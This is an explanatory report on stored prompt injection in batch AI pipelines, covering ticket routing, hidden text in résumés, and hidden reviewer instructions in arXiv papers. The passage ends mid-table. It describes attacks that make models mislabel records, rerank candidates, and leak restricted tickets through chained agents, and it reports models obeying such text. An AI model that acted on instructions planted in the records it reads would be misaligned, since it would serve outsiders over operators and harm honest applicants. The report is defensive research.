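# Stored prompt injection in batch pipelines that process records written by outsiders

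## How text from outsiders reaches a model and the decisions that follow

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a small unit of text) at a time. Because people can give it tasks in ordinary language, organisations now use such models for clerical work such as sorting support tickets, extracting job titles from résumés, summarising reviews and screening email. These tasks used to need staff or a purpose-built classifier. Much of the text comes from people outside the organisation. Here, a *record* is one stored item of that text, and a *batch pipeline* is a system that runs the same model task over many records, usually with nobody watching each call.

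*Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from the task its operator set. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C dates the term to 2022. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV that leads the model to approve it. In a batch pipeline, such an instruction may sit in a database for weeks before a model reads it, and the harm it does depends on how the organisation uses the model's output.

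### One support ticket from submission to decision

Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for developers who want to classify support tickets at scale with Claude models, contains code for the middle of the path from an outsider's text to the decisions that follow. The first and last steps are much the same in any helpdesk.

A customer types a complaint about a late parcel into a web form. The customer controls every character, and nobody else has seen it yet. The helpdesk software then saves the complaint as a ticket in a database. The organisation now decides who may open the ticket and how long to keep it, but the text is still exactly what the customer wrote. A member of staff could read it at this point, but probably nobody does if the pipeline is meant to save staff from sorting tickets.

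Next, software builds the prompt by pasting the ticket into a template that the developer wrote. Anthropic's template contains the model's role, the ticket between a pair of tags, three permitted labels (one for feedback and complaints, one for order tracking, one for refunds and exchanges), worked examples, and an instruction to give some reasoning followed by a single label. *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defences, describes the same construction for résumés, where an application combines the developer's request for the latest job title with the applicant's text. The outsider controls only the text pasted into the template, and normally no person looks at the finished prompt.

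The code sends all of this to the model as one message, so both parties shape the reply, which is at most 500 tokens long. A pattern-matching rule then searches the reply for the reasoning and the label. If it finds no label, the code returns an empty string. Otherwise, the code passes the label on without checking that it is one of the three permitted values. A stricter parser would catch an invented label but not a permitted label that is wrong for this ticket, which is more useful to a customer who wants to jump a queue.

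The result then goes back into the database. Zendesk's *Automatically classifying tickets with intelligent triage* describes a commercial version of this step. A machine learning model, which Zendesk does not identify as a language model, fills in fields for intent, language and sentiment from the ticket's first message, and the software adds matching tags. Support staff can see and correct the fields. But a tag contains only a value, such as an intent or a language, so a later reader can't tell from it that the customer's wording may have determined that value.

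Finally, the organisation acts on the label. A choice or action that relies on the model's output is a *downstream decision*. Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* gives examples such as routing a ticket to a Spanish-speaking team, sending an automatic reply in the customer's language and filling in a product field. Anthropic suggests using the label alone to decide who receives the ticket. The team lead then sees a queue and the customer sees how quickly somebody answers, but nobody reads the model's reasoning, which is the part of the reply most likely to look odd after an injection.

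### Direct, indirect, stored and second-order injection

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies prompt injection by who carries it out. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the text in. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a document or web page, and the main user is often the victim. An injection in a support ticket is indirect because the customer only fills in the form, while the organisation is the model's user. Papers do not always make this distinction. *StruQ*, for example, refers to a résumé as user input, although the applicant never uses the model.

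The indirect form goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier work had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues placed text where an application would later fetch it, and changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat and of test applications they had built on GPT-4. The demonstrations included false summaries, an email program that passed the injected text on to other people, and an assistant that picked the text up again from its saved notes after a reset. These were single worked examples, with no success rates. They also named data-processing pipelines that "work with little oversight", such as spam detection, as possible targets.

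A *stored prompt injection* sits in a database or file until a model reads it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, an early account, describes an application that answers questions about people's favourite books from entries submitted through a web form. One person enters an instruction instead of a title. The application later retrieves that entry alongside a genuine one and gives the attacker's chosen book as somebody else's favourite. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because the form is working as its designers intended. NVIDIA contrasts this with the ordinary case, in which an injection affects only the user who entered it. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* uses the term the same way, for harmful text in stored user data that a model reads later, for instance while summarising database query results.

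"Second-order" is a less settled term. In database security it means roughly what "stored" means here. *CommandSans* (2025), a paper on removing instructions from the input of AI agents (models that can use tools), applies it to text that targets first the model that screens the input and then the agent behind it. The security company AppOmni uses it for a ticket that leads one agent to enlist a more powerful one, a finding that The Hacker News (2025) reported that November. This report uses the term much as AppOmni does. A *second-order injection* is a stored injection that affects a component beyond the first one that read it, such as another model or agent. A ticket that causes a model to mislabel it is a stored injection. It becomes second-order if, say, a wrong summary of it misleads the model that drafts the reply.

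### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the missing boundary a formal definition. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction and some data. Take a task *s*, a piece of data *d*, and a probe *x*, which is a short request that could stand in either place. The separation score is

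sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where D measures how far apart two distributions of outputs lie and E is the average over many triples of task, data and probe. The first term has the probe in the data, the second has it in the instruction. A model that merely joins its two inputs into one string behaves identically in both cases and scores zero. A model that never acts on its data should score high.

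Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers check replies for particular words instead. Each probe has a "witness", a word that appears in the reply only if the model has carried out the probe. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a failed product launch, and the data also contains a question about the name for a group of crows. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered that question. The practical score covers only the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases in which the witness is absent when the probe is in the data. On a set of 9,160 items, no model reached high separation, and rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model either helped little or made the model less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models separate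 instructions from data.

The crow example involves no attacker. Two of the models, Phi-3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, correctly classified the sentence as negative but also answered the question. A pipeline that extracts only the label would have discarded that answer, which was the sign that the model had acted on its data.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how newer models keep track of who is speaking. Developers mark each stretch of input with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical web text in the tags of five roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity alone, which tags surrounded a passage. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight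 OpenAI model. For passages of the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, where the user role got 2%. The style of the text therefore affected the result more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measure of role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

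David C's blunter explanation is that a model has neither data nor instructions, only a next token to predict. The experiments of Ye and colleagues suggest a small correction, because their classifier could learn to recognise the tags, so tags do leave a trace inside the model. But tags and style feed the same internal signal, and whoever writes the record controls the style. The degree of separation between instructions and data can also change. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architectural change that raised scores on the test of Zverev and colleagues by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness. That test uses harmless stray requests, though, so a gain on it doesn't show how a model would fare against a deliberate attack.

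Anthropic's ticket template sends the developer's task and the customer's words in the same user message, so roles do not separate them. The tags around the ticket are ordinary characters within that message. David C thinks such markings can make injection harder, but they are not a boundary.

Current models often resist injected commands. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested carried it out in 0 to 2% of trials, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. They attribute this resistance largely to models having learned to recognize common attacks, and cite exercises in which human testers almost always defeated models that had near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low failure rate on familiar wording is weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar wording.

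### SQL injection, cross-site scripting and the missing cure

Stored attacks are older than prompt injection. In SQL injection, a program pastes text from a form into a SQL database query, and the database runs part of that text as a command. In the second-order variant, as PHP Dictionary's *Second Order SQL Injection* defines it, the application first stores the text in its database, and another part of the application later retrieves and executes it. In stored cross-site scripting, a visitor posts a comment that contains program code, the site saves it, and later readers' browsers run the code. SnailSploit's *Indirect Prompt Injection*, an entry in a security wiki, gives stored cross-site scripting as the closest analogy in traditional security.

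The analogy describes the route well. An outsider writes the text once, the system stores it, and it takes effect in someone else's session, often with that person's permissions. It doesn't extend to the remedy. With a parameterised query, a program gives the database a command with placeholders and supplies the values separately. The database settles the command's structure before it handles the values, so a value that contains SQL is still treated as a value. A language model has no equivalent separation, because the task and the record arrive as one sequence and every later token can depend on any part of it.

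NVIDIA told developers that they could prevent stored prompt injection with the "age-old advice" of sanitising input, as they would against SQL injection. David C's later advice calls this comparison dangerous because it encourages people to expect a complete fix. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword without limit. NVIDIA's more specific suggestions, such as limiting the length of an entry or converting it to a fixed format, are more useful. They work for a field that should contain a book title, but do much less for a support ticket, where the organisation asked for free text.

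David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a trusted component that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. In his view, designers should therefore limit what a confused model can do, and look for another tool if they cannot accept the remaining risk.

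### Three kinds of effect

NIST groups the consequences of indirect injection by whether the attacker aims to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, or extract private information. For batch pipelines, grouping them by where they occur is more useful.

In the simplest case, the model gives a wrong result for the record that contains the text, such as approving a CV or giving a ticket a more urgent label. The author usually has an obvious motive and needs only one field to change. The text doesn't have to be an instruction, since concealed false facts about a candidate (*data injection*, as opposed to *instruction injection*) can also raise a score.

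The second kind is a wrong result for other records. NVIDIA's book example is one case, because the person whose favourite changed had submitted an honest entry. It can also happen when an operator puts several records into one model call to save money, which is called *batch prompting*. Rankings complicate the division a little, because a candidate whose score rises pushes others down a shortlist even if the model assessed the others correctly.

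The third is an unauthorised action, which requires a model with tools, or software that acts on the model's output. AppOmni tested this on the business platform ServiceNow, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When an administrator's agent later processed a ticket from that account, the ticket's text led agents running with the administrator's permissions to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's. This can also happen without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues show a simulated email assistant that was asked only for a summary but sent a confirmation, because a friendly message had asked its human reader for one.

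### What batch processing changes

In a batch run, nobody is waiting for each answer who might notice that it makes no sense, as the person asking might in a chat. OpenAI's *Batch API*, which the company recommends for uses such as classifying large datasets, accepts a file of up to 50,000 requests and writes the results to another file within 24 hours, at half the usual price. It handles each request separately, so the service does not involve batch prompting. Failed requests go into an error file, but a request in which the model followed a customer's instruction instead of the operator's still counts as successful, and its result is stored with the others.

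Individual errors are also harder to notice in a large batch. An Anthropic guide gives 95% accuracy as an example of a threshold for deploying a ticket classifier. On 50,000 tickets, that would allow 2,500 errors, and a few dozen caused deliberately by outsiders would barely change the accuracy. The guide's suggested success criteria cover consistency, new categories, other languages, unusual tickets and fairness between customer groups, but not tickets written to mislead the model.

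The delay between submission and effect hampers both attackers and investigators. An attacker cannot try a wording, see the result and adjust it within minutes. By the time someone questions a decision, the operator may have changed the prompt or the model. OpenAI also deletes batch output files after 30 days by default, so an organisation that kept only the labels would have no model replies to examine once those files are gone.

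In batch work, models also read the same record more than once. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes injected text that stays dormant in documents, emails or calendar invitations until an application retrieves it, and notes that retrieval depends on the text being relevant to somebody's query. A pipeline that processes the whole store reads every record, whether or not it is relevant to a query. Operators have good reasons to repeat such a pass. Anthropic recommends language models for ticket sorting partly because categories can change without extensive relabelling of training data, and new categories are a natural reason to reclassify old tickets. Summaries, sentiment scores and extracted product names may each involve another reading. If staff correct a manipulated label but leave the ticket unchanged, the next run can produce the same wrong label.

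## Résumés: how common hidden text is and what it does to a ranking

Hiring is a natural place to look for stored injections because applicants write their own résumés, gain from a favourable reading and can guess that software will read them first. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for such injections. hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the research, supplied the résumés after removing names and contact details. One dataset of 83,277 résumés comes from a product that matches candidates to jobs and covers July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 résumés come from the applicant tracking systems in which employers store applications, and go back to July 2019.

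### How the detectors find hidden text

A PDF stores each piece of text with a position, a size and a colour. Extraction software usually keeps the words and drops the rest, so a line that is invisible on the page reaches the model as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for differences between the visible page and the extracted text.

The *Hybrid Cascade Detector* first uses fixed rules about size, colour and contrast to pick out text that a reader would probably miss. GPT-5 then reads only those excerpts and judges whether each is an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident, such as a leftover piece of a watermark. The *Visual Discrepancy Analyzer* gives GPT-5 images of the pages along with all the extracted text, and asks it to find words that appear only in the extracted text.

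The researchers used the cascade for the full count largely because it costs less than the analyzer. Its rules clear about 98% of résumés without a model call, so it takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. The analyzer takes about 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 cents. Processing both datasets costs roughly $20 with the cascade and $2,680 with the analyzer.

The researchers checked the two detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching product that both detectors could process. They read a sample from each group by hand.

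| Result | Résumés | Read by hand | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the analyzer flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these figures, Zhang and colleagues estimate each detector's *precision*, the share of flagged résumés that contain hidden manipulation. It is (517 + 0.6 × 276) / 793, or 86.1%, for the cascade and 92.7% for the analyzer. The cascade's false alarms were mostly design elements and template leftovers, while the analyzer sometimes flagged visible text as missing from the page.

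On the full collection, the cascade flagged 2,030 résumés: 993 from the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91%). Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some, but their own validation doesn't quite support that. If 14% of the flags are false alarms in both datasets, about 1,750 are correct, or 0.89% of the collection. Missed cases don't make up the difference in the validation sample, where adding those that only the analyzer caught gives about 724 real cases, still fewer than the 793 that the cascade flagged.

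Cases that both detectors missed could push the number up again, and the check for them is weak. Finding none in 100 résumés is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or more than 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés, twice as many as the two detectors flagged combined. So 1% is a reasonable estimate, though the true rate could be higher or lower.

Other companies' figures vary a lot. Entrepreneur, citing numbers that two firms gave The New York Times, puts the share of résumés with hidden text at 1% for the hiring platform Greenhouse in the first half of 2025, and at about 10% of those the staffing firm ManpowerGroup scans with AI. ManpowerGroup's head of AI solutions told The Independent that the share across all its résumés was probably a "single digit percentage", so the scanned ones may not be typical. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted to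 using hidden text or prompt injections. The survey counted people rather than résumés, and someone who tried the trick once may have sent dozens of clean applications. That could explain part of the gap between 41% and 1%, though probably not all of it.

Rates of hidden text differ little between groups of applicants. In the matching dataset, the cascade flagged 1.26% of people with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with a bachelor's. The technology sector had the most cases, but mainly because it had the most applicants.

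### Most hidden text contains no instructions

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort the flagged cases by type. Data injection made up 90.5% of them in the matching dataset and 95.7% in the tracking-system dataset. Most of it was lists of skills. Other applicants hid extra credentials, made-up experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement.

About 139 of the 196,682 résumés contained instruction injections (9.5% of 993, or about 94, plus 4.3% of 1,037, or about 45). That is 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. Around 60% of these injections combined several well-known techniques, and about 28% simply asked for approval. None used the meaningless-looking strings that researchers produce by optimising an attack against a particular model.

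Accounts of the study often omit this distinction. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, where some of the researchers work, reports that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions, which is roughly fifteen times too high. The law firm Mintz (2026) cites the same 1% in a note to employers, after giving two examples of hidden wording, both instructions.

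It is debatable whether hidden keywords count as prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues include them because an injected prompt can consist of data, and because the applicant hides the text from people but leaves it readable to machines. Their reasoning has some merit, since an employer who asks a model to assess a résumé presumably means the résumé a recruiter would see, and a hidden list of skills changes the assessment without the recruiter's knowledge.

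But a model that credits a candidate with Python because the word is in its input is doing what its operator asked, with bad data. Hiding keywords is also older than screening with language models. The tracking-system dataset contains hidden skills and job descriptions from 2019, and Zhang and colleagues accept that those applicants were trying to influence ordinary parsers and keyword searches. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025), a careers article, puts hidden keywords and hidden prompts together in a grey area between tailoring a résumé and lying in it. That may be a fair judgement of the applicants, but it is less helpful to an engineer.

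Engineers need to distinguish hidden qualifications from hidden instructions because the remedies differ. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, a proposal for a redesigned résumé screener, that separating instructions from data does nothing about invented qualifications in visible text, since the model is supposed to evaluate them. It also does nothing about hidden qualifications once they reach the model. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text catches both hidden qualifications and hidden instructions. It therefore makes sense to keep two figures separate: about 1% of these résumés contained hidden text, and about 0.07% contained hidden instructions to a model.

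Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hidden keywords to hidden commands because many screening systems first split a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A command may get lost at that step, while a hidden skill goes straight into the field that the employer searches. They did not test this explanation, and habit could explain much of the pattern, since applicants have been hiding keywords for a long time.

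### A peak in 2024

In Zhang and colleagues' tracking-system data, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell back within the earlier range, to 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. The share in the matching dataset also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. These results differ from the abstract, where they write that prevalence "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years".

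The estimated number of résumés with hidden text passing through the matching product kept rising, because the total number of applications grew faster than the share with hidden text fell. This increase matters to whoever has to review the flagged files, but it doesn't mean that applicants have become more inclined to hide text.

The researchers attribute the 2024 peak to publicity about prompt injection, and the later fall to applicants' fear of getting caught. Since over 90% of the hidden text contains no instructions, publicity about hidden keywords may better explain the peak. Fortune (2024) reported in December that applicants were reviving the "white font" trick of filling a résumé with invisible keywords from the job posting.

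Hidden instructions may have followed a different trend from hidden text in general. They appear in about 0.11% of résumés in the matching dataset, which starts in 2024, and about 0.04% in the tracking-system dataset, which starts in 2019. The higher rate in the newer dataset could reflect growth, but it could also reflect differences between the applicants in the two datasets.

### Why rare cases defeat a general-purpose detector

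An employer could use an existing prompt injection detector instead of building its own. Zhang and colleagues tested three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text that both of the researchers' own detectors had flagged and a person had confirmed. They measured each detector's precision and its *recall*, the share of the real cases it finds.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Real cases found | Honest résumés flagged (approx.) |
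|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7.0% | 58.3% | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5.0% | 45.5% | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87.0% | 0.9% | 87 | 9,580 |

At 87% recall, DataSentinel flags 87 of the 100 real cases among 10,000 résumés. Those 87 make up only 0.9% of its flags, so it flags about 87 / 0.009, or roughly 9,700, résumés in total. A recruiter who opened every flagged file would read almost the entire pile and still miss 13 real cases. The 0.9% precision is slightly below the 1% that the recruiter would get by picking files at random.

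Rarity causes trouble even for a much better detector. If *p* is the share of résumés with hidden text, *r* the recall and *f* the share of honest résumés that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* / ( *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) )

Suppose a detector also finds 87% of the cases but flags 5% of honest résumés. In a pool of 10,000 résumés with 100 real cases, it flags 87 of those cases and 495 honest résumés, so only about 15% of the résumés it flags are real cases. The cascade reached 86% precision only because its false alarm rate, estimated from the validation sample, was about 0.2%.

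PromptArmor and PromptGuard erred in the opposite direction, finding only seven and five of the 100 test cases. Both are designed to recognise instructions, and most hidden text in résumés contains none. If the test set had the same mix as the matching dataset, only nine or ten of its cases contained an instruction, so these results are less poor than they look. No detector that reads only the extracted text can tell a hidden list of skills from a visible one. The test also somewhat favoured the hireEZ approach, because it contained only cases that both hireEZ detectors had already caught.

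### Ten résumés in one prompt

None of this shows whether hidden text works. The hireEZ files didn't include hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test live systems because they might have harmed real applicants. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of hidden text on a ranking, using invented candidates.

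The researchers took a real advertisement for an IT support specialist, which asks for at least five years' experience, and wrote two pools of ten résumés from one template. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the other, five had ten years and five had five. A model received the advertisement and all ten résumés from a pool in a single prompt, a method called batch prompting, and had to rank them from 1 (best) to 10, with no ties. Text in one résumé could therefore influence how the model treated the other nine. The researchers shuffled the order of the résumés in every round.

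The injected text was a single sentence near the top or bottom of a résumé, and it added no qualifications. It was either *descriptive*, praising the candidate in general terms, or *instructive*, telling the model to rank the candidate above all others regardless of what the résumé contained. The experiment starts after text extraction, so the researchers did not need to hide the sentence.

They used two measures. The *rank gain* of candidate *j* in round *r* is

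Δ(*j*, *r*) = rank without injection − rank with injection

so a candidate who moves from seventh to third has a rank gain of 4, and a negative number means a fall. The *success rate* is the share of rounds in which the rank gain is above zero. With a single injector there were 100 rounds. The table gives the average rank gain in places, followed by the success rate.

| Who injects | DeepSeek-V3.2, descriptive | DeepSeek-V3.2, instructive | GPT-4o-mini, descriptive | GPT-4o-mini, instructive |
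|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.16; 86.2% | 4.09; 85.4% | 0.64; 7.4% | 2.36; 59.7% |
| A more experienced candidate | 1.46; 59.2% | 1.96; 79.0% | 0.11; 13.6% | 1.03; 49.0% |
| A less experienced candidate | 3.04; 41.0% | 6.50; 93.2% | −0.04; 6.8% | 2.64; 45.6% |

Ten equal candidates have an average starting rank of 5.5, so the average gain cannot exceed 4.5 places, which would require the injection to put its author first every time. The success rate cannot exceed 90%, because one of the ten already starts in first place and cannot move up. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to both limits when the injection was only a sentence of praise.

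GPT-4o-mini largely ignored praise but often followed an instruction. One of its results, an average gain of 0.64 with a success rate of only 7.4%, is possible only if nearly every success was a jump from the bottom of the list to the top. That pattern is odd, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the result.

When candidates differ in experience, Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average, but "can occasionally allow" weaker candidates to outrank stronger ones. That fits the GPT-4o-mini results but understates the effect of the instructive sentence on DeepSeek-V3.2. The five less experienced candidates cannot have had an average starting rank worse than 8, the average of places six to ten. They gained 6.50 places on average, which put their average final rank at about 1.5 or better, so the sentence usually moved a candidate with half the experience to or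 very near the top.

The more experienced candidates gained fewer places mainly because they started in about third place on average and so could rise only about two.

### Why the advantage disappears when many applicants inject

Baxi and colleagues then let several candidates use the same sentence, with 30 rounds for each setting. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked equal candidates, the injectors' average rank gain and success rate fell steadily as more candidates used the sentence. The success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline for instructions, while praise hardly affected its rankings however many candidates used it. In the mixed pool, where only one experience group injected at a time, the gains also shrank as more of that group did so.

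Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A ranking of ten has one first place, and the ranks always add up to 55. If *k* equal candidates inject and the model puts all of them ahead of the rest, they share places 1 to *k*, and their average gain is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2

The average gain is 4.5 places for one injector among ten candidates, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and zero for all ten. The average benefit has to disappear once everybody uses the sentence, however strongly a model reacts to it. At that point, the sentence also no longer helps the model distinguish one candidate from another.

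A success rate near zero also suggests that the model breaks ties in a repeatable way and returns to much the same order when all the résumés carry the same sentence. If it ordered ten equal candidates at random every time, about 45% of them would move up by chance between any two rankings.

The disappearing advantage does not help honest applicants. Ranks have a fixed total, so when an injector gains a place, someone else loses one. In a pool of ten, one successful injector pushes the other nine down by about half a place each on average. If nine inject and the model follows their instructions, the tenth candidate drops from an average rank of 5.5 to last. Baxi and colleagues did not measure what happened to candidates who abstained, but the arithmetic suggests that as injection spreads, injectors gain less and those who abstain lose more.

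Real applicant pools are still far from that point. If 1% of applicants hide text independently of one another, a pool of ten has just under a 10% chance of containing at least one who does and about a 0.4% chance of containing two or more. Hidden instructions are rarer, at 0.07% of applicants, so the chance that a pool of ten contains even one is below 1%. An employer who receives an injection will probably have one injector in a pool of honest candidates, which is the condition where Baxi and colleagues found injection most effective.

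The size of the effect may differ in other settings. The experiment covers one job, ten applicants and one template, and uses years of experience as the measure of quality. Real candidates differ in many ways, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. GPT-4o-mini was already an old model when the paper appeared. Nobody reviewed the rankings or drew up a shortlist from them, so it is unclear whether a gain of four places would get an applicant an interview.

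### Newer models and one résumé per call

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models with a different design. The researchers drew 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings, and placed four kinds of hidden content in four parts of the profile. Each model judged one candidate at a time as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the label rose by at least one level.

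The content was an instruction, a list of keywords, invented work experience, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. These are the success rates for some of the models, averaged over the positions in the profile.

| Model and setting | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | False job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
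| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Keywords are the text applicants hide most often, but they were the weakest attack on these models, or within two points of the weakest, in every configuration. This fits the idea that applicants are still writing for keyword searches. Invented experience usually had a larger effect. The false job requirements had the largest effect in nine of the study's twelve configurations, including three of the six above, but they also included instructions on how to classify the candidate, so they can't be compared cleanly with plain instructions.

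GPT-4o-mini followed instructions 12.6% of the time here, compared with 59.7% in the ranking experiment. The wording and the candidates also differed, so the design of the pipeline may not be the only cause, but it could contribute. Among ten equal candidates, even a slight boost changes the order, whereas a label changes only if the boost lifts the candidate past a threshold. A model that sees one résumé at a time also has no competitors to demote.

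Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did much worse than GPT-4o-mini, and more reasoning brought GPT-5 mini down from over 90% to between 9% and 38%. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks (2026)* cites earlier work in which larger and more capable document-ranking models were sometimes easier to hijack.

The figures for minimal reasoning need some caution, though. A bare list of keywords raised GPT-5 mini's label about as often as a direct command, and the position of the text made almost no difference. The model may have been reacting to something all the attacks shared, such as the markup that hid them, or its original labels may have been unstable. Mu and colleagues compared each altered profile with the original rather than with one containing harmless extra text, so their success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

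A smaller test measured more directly whether injection gets unsuitable candidates through. Three annotators with hiring experience labelled 61 job-candidate pairs and agreed unanimously that 19 were not a match. The models rated 5.3% of these 19 as a potential or strong match without an attack, and 42.2% with one, averaged over models and attacks. The sample is small, and the average includes the GPT-5 settings in which almost every attack succeeded.

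The same annotators gave identical labels on only 20 of the 61 pairs, so there is often no agreed right answer for an injection to overturn. The models also disagreed. On 463 unaltered pairs, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of the candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. An honest applicant's chances may depend more on which model the employer uses than on whether a rival has hidden text in a résumé.

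### What employers do about it

Recruiters sometimes find hidden text by accident. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes how the British recruiter Louis Taylor noticed a command to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's résumé only because he had turned all the text black for review. Recruiting News Network relayed another case, in which a résumé contained about 1,500 characters of white text. Software now does some of the detection. hireEZ has built both of its detectors into its products, and Entrepreneur reports that other companies are updating theirs.

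In Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*, recruiters maintain that hidden prompts influence neither the software nor the people who use it. They may be right about systems that only match keywords. But recruiters know only about the attempts they caught, and a hidden instruction that worked would look to them like a good candidate with a high score.

Nathalia Aryani, a human resources director quoted by People Matters, argues that a hidden prompt may gain an applicant little because recruiters often review applications in batches and stop when they have enough suitable people. This depends on the order in which they read. The model's score may matter less if recruiters go by date of application, but if they start at the top of a list the model has ranked, stopping early makes a high place matter more, since applications lower down may never be read.

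Barach advises sending a flagged résumé to a person with the evidence attached, rather than rejecting it automatically, because a false alarm harms a real applicant. At the 86% precision in the hireEZ figures, automatically rejecting all 2,030 flagged résumés would have rejected about 280 people because of a watermark or a badly made template. Telling the model to watch for cheating can also hurt honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues added a line to the prompt that ordered the model to reject anyone trying to cheat, the share of unaltered candidates it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%.

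There is little data on what employers have changed, and the surveys mix hidden text with other kinds of deception. In the Greenhouse survey covered by Fortune, 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, but that includes deepfakes and scripted interview answers. A later Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, summarised in Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), found that more than half of employers had added an extra human interview because of concerns about fake and AI-generated applicants in general. An extra interview may expose a candidate whom the model overrated, but it doesn't help the applicant who lost a place on the shortlist to that candidate.

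## Academic papers: hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Researchers who submit papers have much the same reasons to hide text as job applicants do. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. A reviewer who is short of time can upload the PDF to a chatbot and paste the reply into the review form, whether or not the rules allow it. Some organisers also run a model over every submission. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026), the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence began giving each paper an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human ones with its 2026 edition.

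### Eighteen manuscripts on arXiv

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server where authors post papers, often before peer review. The instructions were in white or microscopic text. On 7 July, Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, searched for phrases typical of such instructions and found 18 papers, one more than the newspaper had. The 18 papers contained four types of instruction.

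| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | A favourable review, in two cases with no mention of weaknesses |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept, with reasons supplied |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Particular strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention |

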